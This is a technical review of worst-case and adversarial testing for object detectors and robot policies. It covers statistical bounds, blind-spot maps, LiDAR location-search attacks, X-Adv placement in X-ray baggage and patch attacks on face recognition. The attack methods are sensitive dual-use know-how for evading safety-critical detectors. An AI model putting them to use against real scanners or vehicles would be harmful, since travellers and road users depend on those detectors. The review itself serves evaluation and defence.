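If 99 random draws produce no miss, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the placements are bad, but not that none are. If exactly one cell in the grid were bad, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 99 draws included it.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns LiDAR object detection, gives the general formula. To show that a failure rate is no higher than α, with a probability of at most δ of passing a system that is worse, a tester needs at least

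$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent trials, all without failure. For δ = 0.05 this is about 3/α, which statisticians call the rule of three. It is a minimum, and any failure during the test raises the number.

The trials must also be independent, and consecutive video frames are not. A thousand frames from ten recordings may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

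This method cannot practically confirm very low failure rates. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. At 100 images a second, that is nearly a year of continuous testing. The paper proposes proving most of the inputs safe and sampling only the rest. If the proof covered all but a thousandth of the inputs, about three million runs without a failure on the remainder would be enough.

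The percentage in such a result depends on how the tester draws placements. If the tester draws every cell equally often, "fewer than 3%" means fewer than 3% of cells. A car could still meet a bad placement more than 3% of the time, because the one bad cell may be where people leave their bins every week.

The rule of three also doesn't apply to guided searches, which use earlier results to choose later placements. Their runs are not independent draws, so a thousand of them without a miss don't support any particular upper bound on the miss rate. Guided searches are often better than random ones at finding misses, so a tester who wants both a good chance of finding a miss and a defensible bound if none turns up should set aside part of the search budget for random draws.

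### Sweeps and layouts

A tester can also move an occluder in small, regular steps. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) slid each of three occluders from left to right across a simulated kitchen scene, so that it passed between the camera and the main object. They did this with 92 object models under 27 kinds of lighting. They tested classifiers, which name the object in a picture without drawing a box around it.

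Simulated pictures were hard for these networks regardless of occlusion. ConvNext-T, for example, scored 82.1% on ordinary photographs but 24.7% on the full simulated set, which also varied the objects' pose and size, the camera angle and the lighting. Ruiz and colleagues therefore tested each network only on objects it recognised in an easy reference view, and measured the share it still recognised at each position of the occluder. By this measure, ConvNext and Swin, two leading families of network, performed about equally well until occlusion became severe, when Swin did better. A sweep like this tests one line of placements thoroughly but provides no information about placements off that line.

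Varying the number of occluders is a poor substitute for varying their positions. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) put 3, 6, 9 or 12 food items around a target on a simulated table, arranged either as a wall between the target and the camera or as a ring around the target. The same number of items hid very different amounts of the target, so a test that varied only the number would have averaged over easy and hard cases. The researchers measured the visible fraction of the target directly. They also checked that each confident detection lay on the target, since a detector can put a confident box on another item.

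If a detector's confidence mostly reflects whether the target is present, and not how much of it is visible, as the paper's title states, the many searches that follow falling confidence may get little warning before a miss. The paper tested four models on tabletop scenes, so this may not hold for detectors of pedestrians or cars.

### Where Grounding DINO overlooks objects

With enough random placements in one scene, the tester can map where the detector is weak as well as find single misses. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* for Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a written prompt such as "object on the street" and returns boxes for whatever matches it. They moved the target rather than an occluder, but the same design would work for either.

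The researchers started with 179 street photographs from LostAndFound, a dataset of small road hazards. In each photograph, they replaced the real object with one made by an image generator that fills a chosen region to match a text prompt. The prompts combined up to four random dictionary words, so some of the objects were very strange. They made 20 versions of each photograph, each with a different object in the same place, and repeated the procedure with four slightly different generator settings.

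Some scenes produced misses almost regardless of which object stood there, while most produced none. When the researchers ranked the scenes by number of misses, the rankings from the four sets of generated pictures correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.96. Their correlation with the ranking from the real objects was weaker, at 0.44 to 0.61. Every object in a scene stood in the same place, so this experiment couldn't separate the effect of the scene from the effect of the place.

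To separate the two, Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of each of several scenes and put a random object at a random position on the road in each copy. They then coloured each pixel by its recall. Scenes that had looked easy contained clusters of misses away from the original position, while Grounding DINO found nearly everything in large areas of the scenes that had looked hard. In one of the easy scenes, it had great difficulty with objects in the lower right corner.

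The researchers concluded that location mattered more than the type of object. When they inserted only a "robot" into images from a second dataset, NuImages, the misses still clustered. The clusters moved from scene to scene and changed with the prompt and the detector. YOLO-World, another detector that takes prompts, missed objects across most of the road, whereas Grounding DINO had distinct blind spots and was more reliable elsewhere.

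The evidence for clustering is good, but the comparison with object type is less well supported. It relies on maps and correlations between scenes, without an estimate of how much of the variation each factor explains. The maps are also noisy at the edges of the road, where few samples fell. Every inserted object had a box of the same size in pixels, although real objects look smaller with distance, so some of the blind spots may be places where the inserted object had an implausible size.

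A detector might also react to traces left by the image generator rather than to the object. In small checks by Mütze and colleagues, plain white ovals pasted onto the road triggered a detection in 175 of 179 pictures, so sharp edges alone can trigger a detection. But in 21 pictures where the generator had filled the region with only road surface, Grounding DINO detected nothing there, which makes it unlikely that traces of the editing produced most of the detections.

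The prompt had a large effect too. On the pictures with generated objects, Grounding DINO missed 16% of objects when the prompt was "object" and 54% when it was "something on the street". Even with the better prompt, the detector produced almost ten false alarms per picture at the low confidence threshold used. For a detector that takes a prompt, the prompt is part of the system under test, so a tester who changes it needs to redraw the map.

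### Positional blind spots in robot policies

An, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a statistical score to decide which clusters on a map are real, since judging by eye is a weak method. They tested robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The policy had to handle one object while an irrelevant second object, the distractor, stood somewhere on the work surface. Only the distractor's position changed.

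They divided the surface into a 7 × 7 grid and ran 20 trials in each cell, each with the distractor at a different random point in the cell, for a total of 980 trials. The only result of a trial was success or failure. Each cell then received a log-likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the counts. One is that the policy fails at the same rate in this cell as elsewhere, and the other is that it fails more often here:

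$$\mathrm{LLR}=\ln\frac{p_{in}^{\,c_{in}}(1-p_{in})^{n_{in}-c_{in}}\;p_{out}^{\,c_{out}}(1-p_{out})^{n_{out}-c_{out}}}{p^{\,c}(1-p)^{n-c}}$$

*n* is the number of trials, *c* is the number of failures, and *p* is the failure rate *c*/*n*. Subscripts show whether a symbol refers to trials inside or outside the cell, and symbols without a subscript refer to the whole grid. The score is zero if the cell's failure rate is no higher than the rate outside it.

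Suppose a policy fails in 252 of the 980 trials, or about 26%. A cell with 12 failures in 20 trials scores 5.3, meaning the observed counts are about 200 times as likely if that cell has its own, higher failure rate than if all cells share one rate. A cell with 6 failures in 20 scores only 0.1, even though its 30% failure rate is above average.

An and colleagues took the seven highest-scoring cells as the blind spot. To check the answer, they also tested the surface on a finer 14 × 14 grid with about ten times as many trials. They compared the two using F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Two other methods had the same budget of 980 trials. One drew positions at random over the whole surface. The other, an adaptive method, ran five trials in every cell and spent the rest on the ten cells that looked worst. These are averages over five policies:

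| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.366 | 0.490 | 0.410 |
| Adaptive | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Equal trials per cell | 0.636 | 0.824 | 0.678 |

The adaptive method spent most of its budget on suspicious cells, but An and colleagues attribute its loss to committing to those cells too early. In five trials, a bad cell with a true failure rate of 40% has at most one failure about a third of the time. An ordinary cell with a rate of 25% has two or more failures 37% of the time, so about 15 of 40 ordinary cells would look worse than that bad one. The bad cell then misses the top ten and gets no more trials.

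The advantage of equal trials over random positions is harder to explain. Random drawing also averages about 20 trials per cell, usually between 11 and 29, and that imbalance seems too small to lower F1 from 0.68 to 0.41. A difference in how the methods ranked their cells may account for part of the gap. The likelihood ratio can't explain the success of equal trials, because when every cell has the same number of trials, it ranks cells in the same order as a count of failures. It is useful instead for showing how strong the evidence for each cell is.

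Grid size also had some effect. An and colleagues tried five grid sizes on one policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>, and F1 peaked at 0.84 for 7 × 7 before dropping to 0.58 for 8 × 8, even though the finer grid used more trials. The 7 × 7 grid may have scored higher partly because its cells, unlike the 8 × 8 cells, line up exactly with the 14 × 14 reference grid. Without π<sub>0.5</sub>, the averages are 0.64 for equal trials, 0.48 for the adaptive method and 0.37 for random positions, so the ranking doesn't depend on the policy used for tuning.

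The method always reports seven cells, even when the blind spot is smaller or absent. For the policy UniVLA, it had perfect recall but a precision of 0.29, the highest possible because the true blind spot covered an area equal to only about two of the seven cells. Reporting only cells that reach a minimum score would avoid this problem.

These experiments test whole policies rather than detectors, so a trial may fail because the policy overlooked the target, chose a bad movement, or bumped the arm into the distractor. The failures still show that position matters, since nothing else changed between cells, and An and colleagues then fine-tuned the policies with demonstrations from the bad regions. The same search on a detector would take less work and be more informative, because each trial needs one image instead of a complete robot task and returns a confidence score as well as a hit or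 miss.

### From many locations to a few

Grids become impractical when several objects act together. Another approach starts with far too many objects and removes the unnecessary ones. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) used it in *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* to find the smallest set of locations at which added objects make a LiDAR detector miss a vehicle. They presented it as an attack, but it also works as a black-box test.

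The problem they set is

$$\min_X |X|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{y\in Y}\,\epsilon(y)\,C(y)<C_t,\qquad Y=M\big(D\cup\{D'(x):x\in X\}\big)$$

*X* is the set of locations and |*X*| is their number. *D* is the original LiDAR scan, and *D′*(*x*) is a small random cluster of points, placed at location *x* to represent an object of any shape. The detector *M* returns the boxes *Y*, each with a confidence *C*(*y*). The factor *ε*(*y*) is 1 if a box overlaps the target vehicle with an IoU above 0.1, and 0 otherwise. The condition therefore requires every box near the target to have a confidence below the threshold *C<sub>t</sub>*, which Zhu and colleagues set at 0.7.

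This test finds the fewest added objects that make the detector miss the vehicle, whereas most worst-case tests fix the number of objects and look for the greatest harm. That minimum is a kind of safety margin, because a detector that fails only after six additions is more robust than one that fails after one.

The search begins with *P* probes. Each probe draws a random set of *Q* locations around the target, adds a point to the scan at each, and records *L*(*X*), the highest confidence of any box near the target. The search then keeps the sets with the lowest values. The 100-cell grid shows why large sets help. If a miss requires objects in two particular cells, a random set of four contains both only once in 825 probes on average, while a random set of 50 contains both about once in four. With sets of 50, 11 probes give a 95% chance of finding the pair, as long as the other 48 objects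 don't cancel the effect.

The selection step then has to work out which locations did the damage. It repeatedly removes a random group of locations *X<sub>n</sub>* and looks at how far the confidence recovers. Each location gets the score

$$W(x)=e^{\,L_0-L(X)}\times\operatorname{mean}\Big(e^{\,L(X\setminus X_n)-L(X)}\Big)$$

where *L*<sub>0</sub> is the confidence in the original scan and the mean covers the removed groups that contained *x*. Suppose the confidence was 0.9 at first and 0.3 with the whole set in place. If removing a group brings it back to 0.8, that group's locations score *e*<sup>0.6</sup> × *e*<sup>0.5</sup> = 3.0. If removing another group changes nothing, its locations score *e*<sup>0.6</sup> = 1.8.

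Finally, the search rebuilds the set from scratch. It adds locations in order of score and keeps each one only if it lowers the confidence further. If the rebuilt set is smaller and still causes a miss, it replaces the old one, and the process repeats until the set stops shrinking. The search doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. If it reports three locations, three are enough to cause a miss, but a better search might find two that suffice.

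Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that concentrates new probes around high-scoring locations. It reached about the same success rates with fewer detector runs. Looking directly for five harmful locations, by random search or by estimating gradients, took many more runs than either version.

### Results on recorded scans and on the road

The main experiment used 200 scans from KITTI, with one target vehicle in each, and a detector called PIXOR. With 1,000 probes per scan, the results depended on how many locations each probe contained:

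| Locations per probe (*Q*) | Scans in which the detector missed the vehicle | Average number of locations in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 3.1 |
| 30 | 82% | 4.2 |
| 40 | 84% | 4.9 |
| 50 | 93% | 5.3 |

The 93% success rate therefore depends on the search as well as the detector. A tester who had stopped at 20 locations per probe would have reported 77% and made PIXOR look safer. The search settings also mattered after Zhu and colleagues retrained PIXOR to resist the added points. The search then succeeded in 34% of scans, but in 59% after they raised *Q* to 60. The final sets also had no size limit. More than half of the successful sets contained at most two locations, but a minority contained many more, which raised the average to 5.3.

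The search succeeded less often against three other detectors, even though it used 5,000 probes per scan. Across 100 scans, its success rate was 89% for F-PointNet, 74% for PointPillars and 71% for VoxelNet. It needed an average of three locations for F-PointNet and about six for the other two.

These experiments add points to the scan, as the ∪ in the formula indicates, but keep the points behind them that a real object would block. The digital result therefore applies to objects that disturb detection without covering the target, and provides little evidence about occlusion in the strict sense.

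A road test avoided this simplification by using real objects and a real sensor. The researchers recorded scans of a parked scene, searched those recordings for two locations that worked across many viewpoints, and placed an object at each. They then drove the LiDAR towards the target vehicle from several directions, in two settings, and collected 801 scans. PIXOR missed the vehicle in 88.5% of them. At the shortest distances, it missed the vehicle in about 80% of scans, because a nearby vehicle reflects more laser points.

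That is strong evidence that the effect exists outside a computer, but it comes from a narrow test. The 801 scans come from a few slow approaches to one vehicle, so they amount to far fewer than 801 independent trials. The search had used recordings from the same places, and Zhu and colleagues warn that locations found on one street may not work on another. They compared the results with the scene before they added anything, rather than with the same two objects placed at random, so the road test alone doesn't show how much the search contributed.

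In digital experiments, Zhu and colleagues scored many locations around 100 vehicles and averaged the scores into a map. Adding random points where the scores were high lowered PIXOR's confidence, while adding them where the scores were low raised it slightly. The choice of location clearly matters, and some added objects make a vehicle easier to detect.

Their explanation is that a LiDAR detector recognises a vehicle mainly by the shape that its points form. On the average maps for PIXOR and VoxelNet, most of the high scores lay around the vehicle's outline, where extra points distort that shape. A distant or partly hidden vehicle returns few points, so adding a handful can change its apparent shape a lot. The network's many layers may then amplify the change. This explanation fits the maps and the lower success at close range. But the two detectors' maps differed in detail, and an explanation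 based on the outline doesn't predict which locations will cause a miss.

### The 2025 re-examination

Earlier work focused on the shape of the added object and kept its position fixed. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) optimised a shape that made a vehicle disappear from the detector's output, and reported that a random object in the same position reduced accuracy only slightly. Zhu and colleagues compared their location search with this method on their 200 scans. The search, with *Q* at 30, succeeded in 82% of scans, and the optimised shape succeeded in 77%.

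Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published a common framework with open code in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, because few studies had shared their code and differences in equipment made results hard to compare. They tested five detectors in it, always including a plain sphere as a control. They discuss Zhu and colleagues' work but did not repeat the location search. Their experiments vary the object's shape at a fixed position, so the results neither confirm nor refute the figures of 93% and 88.5%.

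They do change how one should read such figures. Zhu and colleagues counted a success whenever the detector's confidence in one chosen vehicle fell below 0.7. Cheng and colleagues measure the relative loss of mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.7:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{p_o-p_a}{p_o}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the mAP before the addition and *p<sub>a</sub>* the mAP after it. A detector that falls from 80 to 60 has lost 25%. Under this measure, a box that has shifted too far counts against the detector even if its confidence is still high, so percentages from the two papers are not comparable.

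The plain sphere turned out to be more harmful than the 2020 paper's remark about random objects would suggest. These are the losses for three-dimensional boxes on KITTI and in the CARLA simulator, with shapes that the researchers had optimised on KITTI:

| Detector | KITTI, plain sphere | KITTI, optimised shape | CARLA, plain sphere | CARLA, optimised shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15% | 35% | 48% | 56% |
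| PV-RCNN | 22% | 32% | 41% | 39% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11% | 30% | 32% | 32% |
| SECOND | 10% | 17% | 47% | 46% |

Optimising the shape made the object considerably more harmful on KITTI. In CARLA, it added no harm for three of these four detectors, where the presence of an object alone did the damage. Without the sphere as a control, the whole drop in performance would have seemed to come from the optimised shape. The position of an ordinary object can thus matter more than its design, as Zhu and colleagues had argued, although Cheng and colleagues tested only one position.

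The size of the loss depends on what the researchers score. When they ignored height and compared only the boxes' outlines from above, the plain sphere lowered the five detectors' scores on KITTI by between 1% and 10%. Much of the larger loss for three-dimensional boxes therefore came from boxes with the wrong height or vertical position rather than from vehicles missed entirely, which are a very different error for a car that has to brake.

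The CARLA figures also need caution because that dataset has no boxes for individual vehicles, so the researchers used each detector's own output on the unaltered scans as the reference. The figures therefore measure how much the detector's output changes, and leave out vehicles it missed in those scans. In a separate set of driving scenarios, the sphere sometimes barely lowered mAP. When another car cut in front, PointPillars had an mAP of 0.61 with no added object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with an optimised shape. With added sensor noise, the three figures were 0.73, 0.41 and 0.19.

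Because the framework takes an object's position as an input, researchers could use it to run a location search on all five detectors. Comparing the results with a control of ordinary objects at random positions would show how much of Zhu and colleagues' result came from the search.

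## Searching by reinforcement learning in X-ray baggage

A greedy search places one object at a time, so it can overlook arrangements in which several objects cause a miss only together. Reinforcement learning can find these arrangements because it tries whole arrangements, scores how much each one harms detection, and shifts its later choices towards the harmful ones. X-Adv, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, does this for detectors of prohibited items in X-ray images of baggage. It adds several small objects near the target and optimises both their locations and their shapes. The optimised shapes make it an attack, but the location search could run unchanged with ordinary luggage items, which would make it a worst-case test.

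### From a grid to a policy

X-Adv uses a simulated scanner to relate the object's shape to the image's pixels. With white-box access to the detector, it can calculate the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the shape, which gives the small change of shape that would raise the loss fastest. Following the gradient is much quicker than trying shapes at random.

Liu and colleagues write that there is no such gradient for location. This is true of their own set-up, because they divide the area around the target into a grid. The loss is defined only at separate cells, so it can't be differentiated with respect to location.

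Gradient descent can sometimes optimize placement. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) lists an earlier attack, LOAP, that used it on location as well as appearance. But a gradient describes only very small moves, so the search can get stuck at the nearest location that is bad for the detector, even if a much worse one lies on the other side of the target. The allowed area may also have gaps that a sliding object can't cross. A grid avoids both problems, but the only way to learn about a cell is to try it.

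X-Adv builds its grid from the target's true box, so it needs labelled images. A neural network, the policy, takes the image as input and returns a probability for each cell. The program draws locations from these probabilities, adds the objects to the image there, runs the detector and calculates a reward:

$$G=L_{cls}+\alpha\,\sigma_C$$

*L<sub>cls</sub>* is the detector's classification loss, which is high when the detector gives the target's true class a low score. *σ<sub>C</sub>* is the standard deviation of the chosen locations, and *α* is 0.05. The second term rewards variety in those locations, which Liu and colleagues wanted because real luggage doesn't stay in one exact position.

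The variety term also changes the search's objective. An arrangement with a loss of 2.00 and a spread of 1 gets a reward of 2.05, which is lower than the 2.15 for an arrangement with a loss of 1.95 and a spread of 4. A tester who wants only the most harmful placement should use the term only to keep the search exploring, if at all, and then rank the arrangements tried by loss alone.

### One REINFORCE step

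The policy should give high probabilities to harmful cells. Its average reward on an image *I* is the sum, over all cells *C*, of the cell's probability *π* times its reward. Differentiating this with respect to the network's weights *w* gives

$$\nabla_w J=\sum_C G(C)\,\nabla_w\pi(C\mid I;w)=\sum_C \pi(C\mid I;w)\,G(C)\,\nabla_w\log\pi(C\mid I;w)$$

The second step holds because the derivative of log *π* is the derivative of *π* divided by *π*. The right-hand side is an average over cells drawn from the policy, so the program can estimate it by drawing cells. The reward enters only as a number, so the search does not require differentiating the detector and would also work with black-box access, as long as the detector returns scores.

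After each draw, the program updates the weights, with a learning rate *η* that sets the size of the step:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,G\,\nabla_w\log\pi(C\mid I;w)$$

This rule is called REINFORCE. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that, on average, its updates follow the gradient of the expected reward.

Take three cells with a score of 0 each. The policy turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum, so every cell starts at 1/3. The program draws the second cell and gets a reward of 2, with a learning rate of 0.5. For the drawn cell, the derivative of log *π* with respect to its own score is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and for each of the other two scores it is −1/3. Multiplying by 0.5 × 2 = 1 leaves these values unchanged, so the new scores are −1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The second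 cell's new probability is

$$\frac{e^{2/3}}{e^{2/3}+2e^{-1/3}}=\frac{1.948}{3.381}\approx 0.58$$

and the other two drop to 0.21 each.

One such step shows little about how harmful the drawn cell is. If the program had drawn the first cell instead and received a reward of 1.5, that cell's probability would have risen to 0.51, although it is less harmful than the second. A classification loss is never negative, so every draw makes the drawn cell more likely. Harmful cells end up with higher probabilities only because each draw of them produces a larger increase.

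Suppose the three cells have rewards of 1.5, 2 and 1. Averaged over the possible draws, one update raises the second cell's score by 0.08, lowers the third's by 0.08 and leaves the first's unchanged. A single draw can move a score by 0.67, eight times as much, so the search needs many draws to distinguish the trend from noise. The usual remedy, which is missing from Liu and colleagues' formula, is to subtract a running average from the reward, so that drawing a below-average cell makes it less likely to be drawn again.

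### One decision per image

In X-Adv, the program receives an image, chooses locations and gets a reward, which ends the episode. No choice affects a later one, so the problem is close to a bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machine with the best payout by playing them. Because the policy also takes the image as input, the exact term is a contextual bandit. *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* points out that, without such an input, a reinforcement learning algorithm is simply a way of optimising a function by sampling its values. It should therefore be compared with every other way of sampling, including random draws.

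Unlike a bandit, a policy network trained on thousands of bags might predict the bad locations in a new bag without any search. X-Adv instead trains its policy for 200 iterations on each batch of ten images. With the detector SSD and one graphics card, the location search took 56 seconds per batch and the shape optimisation took 12. At that speed, the 1,776 test images of OPIXray, the knife and scissors dataset, would take about 3.4 hours.

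The program first searches for locations using objects in their plain starting shape, then optimises the shapes at the chosen locations. Liu and colleagues call this a joint optimisation, but the location search does not use the final shapes. This is an advantage for a test with ordinary luggage, because the location search already works with unoptimised objects.

### The placement comparison

To find out how much the learned search contributes, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing locations. They used DOAM, a detector designed for occluded items in X-rays, and optimised the objects' shapes in every condition. Fixed placement used preset positions near the target, and random placement drew positions around it. The greedy search put one plain object at each location in turn and kept the locations with the highest loss. HiXray is a larger dataset that includes batteries, liquids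 and electronic devices. These are mAP values on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means more harm:

| Placement | OPIXray | HiXray |
|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 74.02 | 63.43 |
| Fixed | 51.64 | 44.68 |
| Random | 38.11 | 41.98 |
| Greedy | 29.38 | 40.19 |
| Learned | 23.05 | 38.96 |

The methods rank in the same order on both datasets, which is some evidence that the order isn't due to chance, but the advantage is much larger on OPIXray. Learned placement beat random placement by 15 points on OPIXray and 3 on HiXray, and beat the greedy search by 6 points and 1 point respectively. Part of the difference comes from HiXray itself, where DOAM's average precision for one of the eight classes was almost zero before anything was added, so it could hardly fall. For laptops, average precision stayed above 95 in every condition, and Liu and colleagues suggest that such large items give the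 detector plenty of other information.

The 6-point advantage over greedy search on OPIXray is also uneven, with two of the five classes accounting for about 90% of it. In the other three, the searches were within two points of each other. REINFORCE and random placement both depend on chance, but the paper reports one result per method and no repeated runs, so the 1-point gap on HiXray could well be noise.

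The search budgets were not equal. Learned placement had 200 iterations per batch, or roughly 200 detector runs per image if each iteration ran every image once. The greedy search ran the detector once per location, but the paper doesn't give the number of locations. Fixed and random placement involved no search. The 15-point gap between random and learned placement therefore comes from comparing one random arrangement with the result of about 200 tries. A fair comparison would draw 200 random arrangements for each image and keep the most harmful, which would have a 95% chance of being among the worst 1.5% of allowed arrangements. Without this comparison, the table shows that searching helps, but not that reinforcement learning works better than random sampling.

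The comparison with the greedy search is more informative. For a single plain object, trying every cell finds the highest loss on the grid, so no policy can beat it. If learned placement is better, the reason must be something that one-object trials can't measure. Several objects may act together, or the greedy search may have picked neighbouring cells that all disturb the detector in the same way, while the variety term kept the learned locations apart. Running the learned search with *α* at zero and barring the greedy search from picking neighbouring cells would separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report neither test.

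Plain objects placed without the location search lowered DOAM's mAP on OPIXray from 74.02 to 67.79, while optimised objects at learned locations lowered it to 23.05. The paper doesn't report results for plain objects at learned locations, which is the most important condition for a test that uses ordinary luggage. The location search already calculates the loss for this combination at every iteration. Without those results, the experiment can't show whether a normal bag, packed in an unlucky way, would reduce mAP by a similar amount.

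### Wrong labels and misses

Errors other than missed knives also lower mAP, so a fall from 74 to 23 doesn't mean that the detector missed two-thirds of the knives. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues count any wrong class as a successful attack, even when the detector labels a folding knife as a utility knife. That mistake lowers mAP, but a checkpoint that stops every bag with a prohibited item would still stop the bag. Extra false boxes lower mAP too, and the main experiment produced many of them with high confidence.

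Liu and colleagues also ran a version whose loss rewarded the detector for classifying everything as background, which is much closer to a miss. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, DOAM then missed 1,632 items on OPIXray, 28% more than the 1,274 it missed in the main experiment. Yet its mAP was higher, at 38.82 compared with 23.05, so this version was the milder test when measured by mAP.

A tester concerned about misses should therefore use a reward that measures them, such as 1 minus the highest confidence of any matching box, and report the miss rate at the checkpoint's threshold. Whether a matching box must have the right class depends on the checkpoint. If all prohibited items trigger the same alarm, a box of any prohibited class should count as a match.

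### Which object is hidden?

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues describe the worst case as one in which the prohibited items are "heavily occluded by other items". In the method section, other luggage heavily occludes the added object, which must not cover the prohibited item. These are different tests, and only the one in the abstract concerns an occluded target.

The experiments don't match either description exactly. According to the appendix, an added object can't overlap the central quarter of the target's box by area, but it can overlap the rest. A knife that lies diagonally across its box extends into that outer part, so some of the added objects could have covered part of a target. The paper doesn't report how many did.

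The search also does not select for clutter. It draws locations from the whole area around the target, and any luggage there overlaps the added object. Since other luggage on top of an added object usually weakens its effect, a search for the highest loss would, if anything, avoid the most cluttered cells. The experiments report results by type of item and not by degree of overlap, although OPIXray's occlusion levels would have allowed both. "Worst case" here means the most harmful placement that the search found, and the results provide no particular evidence about heavily occluded knives.

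### Eighty real scans

All of this took place in edited images, which multiply finished colours and so only approximate a real scan. Liu and colleagues also made real versions of the added objects, packed them in boxes with belongings borrowed from staff and students, and collected 80 images with a commercial scanner of a type that stations and airports use. They had designed the objects on one DOAM model and then ran three detectors, trained on separate scans, on the new images:

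| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.35 | 95.35 | 96.20 |
| Same 80 images, objects added digitally | 30.28 | 27.18 | 29.56 |
| Real objects, best placement found | 33.16 | 24.67 | 29.46 |
| Real objects, after small shifts and rotations | 50.97 | 57.38 | 51.38 |
| Real objects, random placement in the case | 76.17 | 75.57 | 77.26 |

The digital results predicted the real ones well. In the real scans, the effect was weaker for DOAM, practically equal for LIM, and stronger for Faster R-CNN, although Liu and colleagues write that it was weaker. This supports using the simulated scanner to find failures, at least for the kind of object it was fitted to.

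The last three rows use the same kind of object, so they show the effect of placement better than anything in the digital experiments. For DOAM, random placement lowered mAP by 15 points and the best placement lowered it by 58. But random placement is a much weaker baseline here than in the digital experiments, because it covers the entire case rather than only the area around the target. The 43-point gap therefore combines the effect of being near the target with the effect of being in the right cell.

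Small shifts and rotations recovered 18 of the 58 points lost by DOAM and 33 of the 71 lost by Faster R-CNN. The failure persists under small movements, but it depends on fairly exact placement. A tester should report both the mAP at the worst placement, which shows how badly the detector can do, and the average over small shifts around it, which gives a first idea of how large the region of failure is and so how likely a bag is to end up in it by accident.

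Eighty images across four classes is only about 20 per class on average, so one missed item can change a class's recall by about 5 percentage points. The differences between the three detectors are too small to mean much with so few images, but a fall from over 90 to around 30 in all three can't be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues ran research detectors on images from a commercial scanner because the scanner's own detection software is a trade secret they could not access. They nevertheless write in their ethics statement that even commercial systems can "still be easily deceived". Their results make this plausible but do not demonstrate it. They reported their findings to two companies that supply X-ray inspection services and to an airport user, and noted that human inspectors still check the luggage.

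The digital experiments provide some evidence of how well failures carry over from one detector to another. Liu and colleagues optimised objects on each of four detectors and tested them on the other three. On OPIXray, average mAP across the detectors was 71 on clean images, 22 when the search and the test used the same detector, and 39 when the search used a different one, so about two-thirds of the loss carried over. But all four detectors extract image features with the same older network, VGG-16. A commercial system built on a different network might share fewer of the weaknesses.

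Liu and colleagues chose surrogates because an inspector would not let an intruder run the scanner hundreds of times. An authorised laboratory can run it that often, so if the manufacturer's software returns confidence scores, the laboratory can use them as rewards and search on the real system.

### The XAD dataset

Liu and colleagues published their scans as a dataset called XAD, so that others can test a detector without repeating the search. It has 4,537 clean training images and 1,050 test images. The test images show 210 arrangements of luggage, each scanned five times, first without any added object and then with one, two, three and four. DOAM's mAP fell with each step:

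| Added objects | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 91.74 | 72.98 | 50.10 | 30.83 | 27.50 |

Scanning the same arrangement with and without the objects is a good design, because the rest of the luggage is the same in both images and can't explain the difference. But XAD lacks a control with ordinary objects. Each step adds both another optimised shape and more clutter, so their effects can't be separated from the scores alone. A plain object, like the sphere that Cheng and colleagues used with LiDAR, would help separate them.

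XAD is also a fixed collection, containing objects that Liu and colleagues optimised on their own models. A new detector may do well on it and still fail on other placements, so a worst-case test requires a new search on that detector.

### Position and pattern together

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, searched for a patch's position and pattern together. They worked mainly on face recognition, where a network matches a photograph to a name, and added the patch, a small printed pattern, to the face. Their main argument is that position and pattern depend on each other. When they optimised a pattern at one position and then tried it unchanged at every other allowed position, it still worked near the original position but mostly failed elsewhere.

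Their program therefore chooses the position and the pattern together. A single network outputs a probability for each position, as a map the size of the image. It also sets the step size and the weight of each of several surrogate models used to generate the pattern. The program then submits the result to the real system, whose score is the reward. REINFORCE updates the network after every five attempts, for at most 50 rounds.

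Before drawing a position for the patch, the program sets the probability of every forbidden position to zero. This is an easy way to build the rules of a valid test into a learned search, and it means none of the budget goes to scenes that the tester would have to discard.

These are averages over three face recognition models, for the task of making the system return any wrong name. The queries are those that a successful search needed:

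| What the search changes | Success | Queries to the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 42% | 475 |
| Pattern only | 50% | 2,189 |
| Both, alternately | 65% | 1,566 |
| Both, in two steps | 74% | 1,467 |
| Both at once | 77% | 20 |

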